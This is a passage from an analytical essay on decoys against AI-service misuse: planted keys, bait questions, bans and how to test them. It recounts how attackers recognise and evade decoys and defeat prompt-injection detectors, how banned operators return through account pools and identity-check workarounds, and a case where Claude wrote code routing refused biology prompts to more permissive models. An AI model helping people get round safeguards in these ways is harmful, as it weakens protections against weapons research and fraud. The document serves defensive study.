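The difficulty of finding missed attacks also makes it hard to measure a decoy's reach, the share of all misuse attempts that encounter it. The provider can use its logs to count the attempts that encounter the decoy, but the total includes misuse that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. OpenAI began investigating the network after a lead from WhatsApp. Such leads could help estimate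 reach. If other companies reported 200 abusive accounts and 30 of them had already encountered a decoy, reach would be about 15 per cent, provided that the reported accounts were typical.

Planted tokens and fake endpoints largely avoid the base-rate problem because honest users hardly ever encounter them. Suppose that 2 per cent of the hostile conversations in the example involve a planted key, and that 1 honest conversation in 10 million does so by accident:

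| Decoy | Reach | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait question shown to everyone | 100% | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Bait question after a classifier | 90% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| Planted key | 2% | 200 | 10 | 95% |

The planted key has the best precision and needs no classifier, but even if it stopped every attacker who used it, it could directly prevent only 2 per cent of the misuse. Microsoft's fake login details had a similar limit, since they reached only one in five of the phishing sites the company monitored.

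Low reach matters less if one alert exposes a large operation. A thief who tests a planted key may control hundreds of accounts, and the provider might be able to link them through payment details or internet addresses. The 200 alerts could then lead the provider to far more than 200 hostile conversations. Linking accounts this way would help most against organised groups.

A provider could also increase reach by planting more keys, for example in public code, but honest people and their AI agents would come across them more often. Some agents would use the keys by mistake, as one did in *Optional Traps*. If honest agents came across planted keys a million times a day and used them one time in a thousand, they would add 1,000 false alerts to the 200 true ones, and precision would fall from 95 to about 17 per cent.

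## How attackers learn to recognise decoys

When more attackers encounter a decoy, more of them have a chance to recognise it and warn the rest. Wide use can therefore reduce the share of attacks the decoy stops, even if no attacker becomes more skilful.

### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that each contact with an attacker has a chance *x* of exposing the decoy, and that whoever recognises it tells all the others. The chance that it is still secret after *N* contacts is then:

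(1 − *x*)^*N*

If one contact in 1,000 exposes the decoy (*x* = 0.001), it stays secret for 1,000 contacts on average. The last column below assumes that the decoy stops nine attacks in ten while it is secret and none afterwards.

| Contacts | Chance that the decoy is still secret | Average share of attacks stopped so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 57% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 9% |

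A test of 100 attacks would give a fair estimate of the decoy's value over its first 100 contacts but overstate its value over the first 10,000 almost tenfold.

If the hypothetical service with 10,000 hostile conversations a day put the same bait question in all of them, the decoy would reach 1,000 contacts in less than two and a half hours. To have a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for 30 days, it could be exposed no more than about once in 2.8 million contacts. No small test can show that a decoy is this hard to recognise. If nobody recognises it in 100 contacts, *x* could still be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three, and at that rate a decoy lasts 33 contacts on average.

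### Independence and sharing

The formula treats every contact as a separate chance of exposure. That assumption is too pessimistic when a few scripts send most of the traffic, as happened with the fake AI servers, because 60,000 requests from one script give its owner far fewer than 60,000 chances to notice the decoy. It is too optimistic when attackers learn from experience. *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks* (2024), which studies where to place decoys among real computers, also assumes independent attacks and lists this as a limitation. Real computers and honeypots respond differently, so an attacker who has tried both may be better at judging the next one.

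The formula also assumes that attackers share everything they learn. If only one in ten attackers who recognise the decoy tells the others, it lasts ten times as long and has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 contacts. Someone who jailbreaks a model for private use may keep quiet, since a public warning would prompt the provider to change the decoy. A reseller of stolen access has more reason to warn customers, who will not pay for fake servers. Secrets can also get out without any contact, as the leak of Claude Code's source code showed.

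*The Art of The Scam* (2019) suggests that decoys may catch fewer attackers when attackers can easily see each other's warnings. It examines decoys that fraudsters placed on Ethereum, a public blockchain where users can publish small programs that hold money. Each program seemed to contain a mistake that would let a visitor take the money, but visitors who paid in to exploit it lost their payment. Most of the successful decoys caught only one victim. Of 282 decoys, 87 had public comments, mostly warnings. Sixteen of these 87 had caught someone before the comment appeared, and only four caught anyone afterwards.

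The warnings may not explain the whole difference, because 21 fraudsters withdrew their money after a comment appeared, which left nothing to attract anyone. Knowledge of a decoy would probably spread more slowly on a chat service, where attackers cannot see each other's conversations, than on a public blockchain, where anyone can read the transactions.

Insects spread warnings far less well than human attackers do. An individual insect can learn to prefer or avoid a plant, but a flea beetle that leaves a turnip rape border cannot warn the beetles in the next field. Some insect signals help the farmer, such as the harlequin bug's pheromone, which draws other bugs to the same plant. Natural selection could make a trap crop less attractive if the insects that prefer it have fewer offspring, but that takes generations, while a warning posted online can spread within hours.

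### What gives a decoy away

Bridges and colleagues sort the signs that expose conventional honeypots into four kinds, and consider how far a language model could hide each of them:

| Sign | What a language model can do | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Contents that do not fit the machine, such as default settings | Write varied, plausible files and messages | Low-level network characteristics |
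| Unnatural responses or timing | Vary its replies to suit the context | Delays unlike those of real software |
| Actions that have no real effect | Report success convincingly | The missing file, download or connection |
| Several weak signs that a program combines | Make fixed lists of signs less useful | The combined evidence |

When a decoy lacks the effects of a real system, the gap is especially hard to hide because defenders often leave those effects out on purpose. For example, a defender cannot let a honeypot take part in real attacks, so attackers can check whether it does. Attackers can detect decoy replies in a similar way when they can test the answers.

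Language models have made honeypots more convincing, but not reliably. In one experiment in the survey, five graduate students judged more than 1,400 replies from a command line simulated by GPT-3.5 and found only 52 per cent convincing. Models newer than GPT-3.5 should do better. In a separate three-week deployment, attackers entered an average of 5.83 commands on the best honeypot that used a language model, compared with 2.96 on a conventional one.

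Attackers can also use language models to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* reports that an AI agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt contained clues, but only 19 per cent without them.

Some attackers can avoid a decoy without touching it. *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021) describes internet scans that identified 21,855 honeypots of nine common types. The search engine Shodan also publishes a score for how likely an address is to be a honeypot, although it gave many of these honeypots the lowest score. Public lists are a particular threat to decoys that only have to raise an alert, because such a decoy still works if attackers recognise it after touching it, but not if they find it on a list and avoid it.

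### Trapdoors in image classifiers

A defence for image classifiers shows that a decoy can do well in tests and still fail against an attack designed for it. Attackers can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. They find these changes with a program that repeatedly adjusts the picture to bring the classifier closer to the wrong label.

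In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which is unrelated to the honeypot scans, Shan, Wenger and colleagues trained image classifiers to have deliberate weaknesses called trapdoors, faint patterns that made the classifier choose a particular label. An attack program altering a picture to get that label tended to find the trapdoor first, because it was easier to find than the classifier's natural weaknesses. A detector then rejected any picture that produced activity inside the classifier too similar to the trapdoor's.

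When every label had a trapdoor, the detector caught at least 94 per cent of attacks by each of six standard programs on four sets of images. It also rejected 5 per cent of ordinary pictures, which would be a high false-alarm rate for a busy service. None of the six programs took the trapdoors into account, but Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about them. One removed the trapdoors from a copy of the classifier and attacked the copy, but the resulting pictures fooled the original no more than 6.7 per cent of the time.

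After a conference accepted the paper on the honeypot defence, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, offered to test the defence. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), he reduced the basic version's detection rate to zero after two and a half hours of work. He published the result in September 2020, two months before the conference.

Ordinary attacks nearly always ended near a trapdoor, which helped to expose the trapdoors. An attacker could run several attacks, average the internal activity they produced, and estimate the pattern the detector checked for. The next attack could then avoid that pattern.

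Shan and colleagues tried adding more trapdoors and making the detector check a random sample of the classifier's internal values. In their tests, the random sampling helped more, and cut the success rate of one of Carlini's attacks from nearly 90 per cent to about 40 per cent. Carlini did not test the amended defence.

In June 2021, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues defeated a version of Shan and colleagues' detector that used random sampling (*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*). Their attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, compared with the 2 per cent that Shan and colleagues had originally reported. It still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the detector strict enough to reject half of all ordinary pictures. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the attack evaded their detector.

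These attackers could inspect the classifier's internal workings, which users of a chat service cannot do. Decoy replies may therefore stay effective for longer than trapdoors did, but attackers can still collect and compare them.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Defences for language models have since failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

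Two of the defences relied on a secret, as decoys do. Both were meant to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads. One used a honeypot prompt, which gave a detector model a dummy task and treated failure at the task as a sign that the model had followed instructions in the text instead. The adapted attack got past this defence in every case.

The MELON defence ran the model a second time with a hidden dummy request and looked for actions that appeared in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with full knowledge, so secrecy gave some protection but did not stop most attacks.

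Tests with fixed prompts can also make a weak defence look as good as a stronger one. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared two simple defences on 300 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. They were Self-Reminder, which Li and colleagues had compared with HoneyTrap, and spotlighting, which tells the model to treat part of its prompt as data. With fixed prompts, 8 per cent of attacks succeeded against Self-Reminder and 7 per cent against spotlighting. When the attacker could adapt, 16.3 per cent succeeded against Self-Reminder and 31.3 per cent against spotlighting.

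*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks reached a 50 per cent success rate against some defences that had done well against fixed attacks. But it used 420 cases for the fixed attacks and a "vulnerable subset" of 40 for the adaptive ones, so the choice of cases may explain part of the increase.

Tests of the chat decoys have so far used mainly prepared messages and general-purpose attack programs, and HoneyTrap's "adaptive" attacker sent only one message. The reported success rates are therefore best read as estimates for decoys that attackers do not yet know about.

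### Refreshing, varying and announcing decoys

Defenders can replace a decoy before attackers expose it. If the decoy in the first example changed after every 100 contacts, and attackers had to start learning again each time, it would keep stopping about 86 per cent of attacks. The hypothetical service would need 100 new versions a day, so a program would have to write them. Microsoft had far fewer contacts and replaced its fake companies every two weeks.

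Most operators of conventional honeypots seem to change them rarely. *Gotta catch 'em all* found that only 2.3 per cent of honeypots had changed their internet address between scans, and recommends moving them and varying their settings. *Farsighted Risk Mitigation of Lateral Movement Using Dynamic Cognitive Honeypots* (2020) proposes moving them within a network by turning different idle machines into honeypots at different times.

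A provider could also give different users different decoys. With 100 versions, 10,000 contacts would expose each version only about 100 times, and a warning about one would not identify the others. If each account received unique wording, a published example could reveal which account it came from. But an attacker with several accounts could compare the versions and suspect any detail that changed. Attackers could sometimes get past the false answers of Russinovich's protected models by similarly comparing many of them.

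Refreshing or varying decoys doesn't help much if attackers learn to recognise the method behind them. Two fraudulent Ethereum programs that used the same trick could have code that was only 11 per cent similar. *The Art of The Scam* describes a detection tool that could still recognise many of these programs because it examined what the code did. Similarly, if a chat service always answers suspicious requests with vague text and a follow-up question, new wording may not hide the pattern.

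When defenders announce that they use decoys, attackers still have to work out which targets are fake, and they may doubt real targets too. In the Tularosa Study, attackers who had been warned targeted more decoys. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that attackers who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. Bridges and colleagues point out that the possibility of a honeypot also gives attackers a reason to check a target before using a valuable or secret technique on it.

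Defenders can add to attackers' doubt with "fake honeypots", real systems disguised as decoys to scare attackers away. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) attributes this idea to Rowe and colleagues. A small experiment in *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) tested a related form of disguise. Concealing the usual features of honeypots attracted more attacks to them, but concealing the features of real machines as well made no significant difference. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

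Announcing that decoys exist harms honest users more if they rely on the things it casts doubt on. A warning that some stray API keys are fake does them little harm, unlike a warning that some of a chat service's answers are false.

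## Do attackers stop, return or go elsewhere?

An attacker who recognises a decoy or is banned by the provider may give up, but can also open a new account or switch to another model. This problem hardly arose in most of the successful trap-crop systems, because growers killed or removed the pests that gathered on the trap crop.

### When a ban works like a pesticide

The trap-crop formula shows how much depends on whether banned attackers return. For an AI service, *P* is the long-run share of attackers on the real service, and *dT* is the share of those on the decoy who leave it in each period. As in the earlier worked example, let *an* × *dC*, which measures how readily attackers move to the decoy, be 0.25. If 2 per cent of attackers leave the decoy in each period, then:

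*P* = *dT* / (*dT* + *an* × *dC*) = 0.02 / 0.27 = 7%

Now suppose that the provider also bans 30 per cent of the attackers on the decoy in each period, and that all of them return at once with new accounts. A banned attacker has left the decoy just as surely as one who lost interest, so *dT* rises to 0.32:

*P* = 0.32 / 0.57 = 56%

The bans have moved about half of all attackers from the decoy to the real service, assuming that returning attackers are as likely as before to choose the decoy. If they all went straight to the real service, the figure would be 65 per cent.

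If banned attackers never return and no new ones arrive, about 7 per cent of the original attackers would be left after ten periods. The next table covers a fixed group of attackers, 93 per cent of whom are using the decoy when the bans begin. The last column gives the time until the real service has fewer attackers than it would have had with the decoy and no bans.

| Banned attackers who return | Highest share of the original group on the real service | Periods until the bans help |
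|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2 |
| Half | 25% | 24 |
| Nine in ten | 47% | About 150 |
| All | 56% | Never |

A ban therefore works like a pesticide only if the banned attackers stay away. If nine in ten return and a period is one day, bans take about five months to help, and attackers may well have learned to recognise the decoy by then. A provider that cannot keep attackers out may do better to leave them on the decoy.

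The model underestimates the effect of bans in one respect, because its attackers get new accounts instantly and for free. In practice, a new account takes time and often money, and replacing accounts leaves attackers less time to use them.

### Banned attackers who came back

The largest documented cases of return involve bulk copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how three Chinese AI labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The labs used proxy services that resell access to Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic calls such networks "hydra clusters" and reports that when it bans an account, a new one takes its place.

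Public exposure did not stop the labs. The February report attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot. In its September report, Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July and more than 23 million from Moonshot between May and July. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. By then, both labs were also secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude, which added a different kind of traffic.

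Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anyone who measured only the first pool would have concluded that the ban had ended the copying.

Operators with far fewer resources also use multiple accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated political news. OpenAI (2025) traced a malware development effort to a Russian-language operator who managed multiple ChatGPT accounts through proxies.

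In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that hid the users' locations. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

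None of these cases provides a return rate. Published reports favour persistent attackers, because those who give up after one ban leave nothing to write a case study about. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't provide a return rate either, since nobody outside the company knows how many of the accounts belonged to the same people. A provider could take a random sample of banned operators and search for them again a month later. This would give only a minimum rate, because the search would miss operators who had disguised themselves well.

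To make bans last longer, Anthropic tries to link proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them all together. It also watches for an operator's working habits, which are harder to change than an email address. When it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require people to prove their identity.

Identity checks make it harder for attackers to return, but criminals are already working on ways around them. One group in the September report automated passing the identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later. It also lured people into completing a genuine check through its own server and then took over their sessions. Another attacker rotated stolen API keys to hide its requests among those of the keys' owners. Revoking a stolen key stops the attacker from using it, but banning the account would punish the victim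 of the theft.

### Moving to another model

The virology platform's developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After the bans, the developer extended the fallback to route biology prompts to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a prohibited prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

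Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, but the model's safeguards made the results worse and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then continued the project with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American lab's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

A campaign may also target several providers from the start. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. If DeepSeek copied less from Claude, it could copy more from ChatGPT.

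Misuse is hardest to track when it moves to models that people run on their own machines, because no provider sees the requests. A consultant used Claude to build a mass-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, and the finished system uses only local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from doing further development with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

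Diverting attackers to a less capable model can still reduce harm. One researcher spent several weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help, and much less help than a more capable model would have.

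The earlier formula for the share of misuse a decoy removes, *r* × *e* × (1 − *d*), treats every displaced attack as equally harmful. Let *w* be the harm a displaced attack does elsewhere, as a fraction of the harm it would have done on the original service. The share of harm removed is then:

*r* × *e* × (1 − *dw*)

In the earlier example, the decoy removed 9 per cent of misuse when half of the stopped attackers went elsewhere. If the other model is half as useful to them (*w* = 0.5), the decoy removes 13.5 per cent of the harm. But the other model can be more useful to them (*w* > 1). If the platform drives a virologist to a more permissive model, they may get an answer that Claude would have refused to give.

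### After the police took down DDoS services

Criminologists have measured displacement more thoroughly for another online crime, DDoS-for-hire. Customers of these websites, also called booters, pay for subscriptions, starting at a few dollars, that let them flood a victim's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied an international police operation that began in December 2022 and targeted these services.

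In the first wave, police seized the web addresses of 48 services. Twenty-five returned, half of those within 19 hours, usually under a very similar name. In May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 services, nine of which they had seized before. All 11 returned, in a median of 42 hours. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, a first round of bans on an AI service could look more effective than later rounds, because the people who give up easily would be gone before the later rounds began.

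Services that returned after the seizures drew 80 to 90 per cent less traffic at their new addresses than at their old ones. Yet the number of DDoS attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave of seizures and recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may not have caused all of that fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The second wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

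Measuring traffic to the seized services therefore gave a very different result from counting attacks. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that such services reported, survived both waves, and new small services opened. Many customers could have moved to one of these or found another way to attack. A quarter of the internet addresses recorded at the seized sites appeared at more than one of them, so at least some customers already knew of alternatives. Someone looking for another chatbot could find one even more easily.

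An earlier operation had a similar outcome. Police seized the web addresses of 15 services in 2018, but APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that one service's new address was among the world's million most popular sites three days later. Its operator had registered the address in advance.

As part of the 2022 operation, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) also ran decoy DDoS services that let people register but gave them no attack tools. Investigators collected the registrants' details, and the NCA said that it or the police would contact those in the UK.

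Vu and colleagues estimate that these fake sites drew 7,001 visits in about two months, with a peak of 1,234 on 30 December. Each received about four times as many visits as the average seized or returned site, although the comparison favours the fake sites because police had just closed many of the others. The fake sites were mostly inactive after about a week, and users of a hacking forum warned each other about them.

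The fake sites opened around the time of the seizures, so we cannot tell from the figures how much either contributed to the fall in attacks. The NCA mainly wanted to weaken trust in the market, and there is some sign that it succeeded. In forum posts, people expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier, and few still seemed to believe that the services were legal. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that it would be a win if teenagers and gamers stopped using the services, even if committed criminals did not. Decoys on an AI service might similarly deter casual misuse but have little effect on a lab with thousands of accounts.

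Some attackers did not notice the takedown. Months later, one customer's software was still sending a seized service requests to attack the same few victims. A decoy can keep such software occupied for a long time if nobody checks the results.

### How a split test can invent a reduction

Online services usually test a change by randomly dividing accounts into two groups and making the change in only one. When the change is a decoy, this test can show a large reduction in misuse that did not happen.

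Suppose 500 attacks would normally occur in each of two groups of accounts. The provider turns on decoys in the first group, and the people behind 200 of its attacks get frustrated and open new accounts, which fall into the second group. The provider counts 300 attacks with decoys and 700 without, an apparent reduction of 57 per cent. The total is still 1,000. Beetles that leave a trap crop for the untreated plot next door cause the same error in field trials.

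In general, if a share *m* of the attacks moves from the decoy group to the other group and none stop, the apparent reduction is:

2*m* / (1 + *m*)

Even if only a tenth of the attacks move, the decoy seems to prevent 18 per cent of attacks, because each attack that moves lowers one count and raises the other. If half of the 200 attacks in the example stopped and the other half moved, the counts would be 300 and 600. The decoy would appear to halve attacks, although the total had fallen by only 10 per cent.

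A different error arises if the 200 attacks move to another company. The provider then counts 300 attacks in the group with decoys and 500 in the group without. It correctly finds 40 per cent fewer attacks on its own service, but the total across all services has not changed.

Large operators cause a further problem because their accounts would fall into both groups. Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts at the peak of its campaign, so a random split would have put about 1,750 in each group. It could have compared the answers to find the accounts without decoys, then sent its important requests through those. Attackers already run such comparisons. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

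### A test that would answer the question

A better test would assign decoys to whole regions or products, since attackers can change accounts more easily than regions or products. In a partial precedent, the NCA bought Google advertisements from December 2017 to June 2018 that warned people in the UK who searched for DDoS services that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues recount that attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The apparent effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. But only the UK received the warnings, so something else about the country could have caused the difference.

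The provider would therefore need enough regions to rule out chance. If it randomly picks two of four regions for decoys, it has a 1 in 6 chance of picking the two where attacks were going to be lowest anyway. If it picks five of ten, that chance falls to 1 in 252.

Assigning decoys by region has a weakness too, because many of the attackers in Anthropic's report used proxies to hide their locations. Most of the accounts through which Moonshot relayed its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Assigning decoys by product might separate attackers better if the products are different enough. For instance, a person who wants an agent to write malware may not be satisfied with a simple chat window.

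The provider could also test directly whether attackers move between regions by using decoys in, say, 20 per cent of regions and later in 80 per cent. After the increase, total attacks across all regions should fall further if decoys end attacks, but will stay about the same if attackers only move.

The main outcome should be the number of harmful completions, meaning answers from the real model that contain usable harmful content. Alerts and blocked requests are poor substitutes, because both can rise while attackers get more of what they want. Reading a random sample of conversations would find almost no misuse, as the base-rate calculation showed. The provider could instead store conversations from both groups, run a later and better classifier over all of them, and have reviewers judge what it flags without knowing which group each conversation came from. This would miss customers whose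 contracts prevent the provider from keeping their data, and the virology platform hid its requests by using a service with such a contract.

Both groups would need the same filters, repairs and rules for banning accounts, the kind of control *Optional Traps* used. Because bans can leave a decoy without attackers as well as reinforce it, the provider might run a second comparison that changes only the banning rules.

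The provider should also run the test until attackers are clearly warning each other about the decoy, and then for at least several more weeks. A one-month study of the DDoS takedown would have shown a substantial fall in attacks but missed the recovery, and a one-week study of the fake sites would have missed their collapse.

Finally, someone has to look for the attackers elsewhere. AI companies already exchange some of the information this requires. Anthropic found a political influence campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform. Before a test, companies could agree to search for the same operators and report how many they find. They would still miss anyone who had switched to running a model on a private computer.

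Counting harm to victims would avoid some of these gaps. Vu and colleagues could see that DDoS attacks had recovered because they had four sources of data on the attacks themselves, including two networks of honeypots that imitate machines attackers use to amplify traffic. Complaints from victims might serve the same purpose for AI-assisted scams. When someone seeks instructions for a weapon, there may be no victim to count, and the provider would have to count harmful completions instead.

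The decoy studies discussed so far fall well short of this design because the chat decoys were not tested on live users and the published accounts of the large deployments include no comparison group.

### Advantages that a farmer does not have

The most obvious advantage of decoys on AI services over trap crops is that they take up no land. A farmer who doubles the width of a trap-crop border gives up part of the harvest, but a provider can add a thousand fake endpoints without removing any real ones. The provider mainly has to run the decoys and deal with honest users who encounter them by mistake.

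If decoys are easy to copy, adding more can partly make up for bans that fail to keep attackers away. In the earlier example, 56 per cent of attackers were on the real service when everyone who was banned returned. If the provider had ten times as many decoys for each real target, *an* × *dC* would rise from 0.25 to 2.5, and the share on the real service would fall to 11 per cent. This applies best to fake endpoints and planted keys, where an attacker chooses among many separate targets. It also assumes that attackers cannot tell decoys from real targets.

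The operator can also act on what a decoy reveals, whereas a farmer can't use a beetle on a squash border to work out which other beetles will arrive. People who registered on the NCA's fake sites gave the agency details it could use to contact them. A single account can also expose a whole operation. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to one account through their shared infrastructure, and traced the sites to a French advertising agency.

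This suggests that a provider could leave an attacker on the decoy while it looks for linked accounts, and then ban all the accounts at once, rather than banning each attacker as soon as the decoy catches them. That would reduce the share of attackers who can return immediately from a spare account. The delay is safe only if the attacker's other accounts are also on decoys or under close watch.
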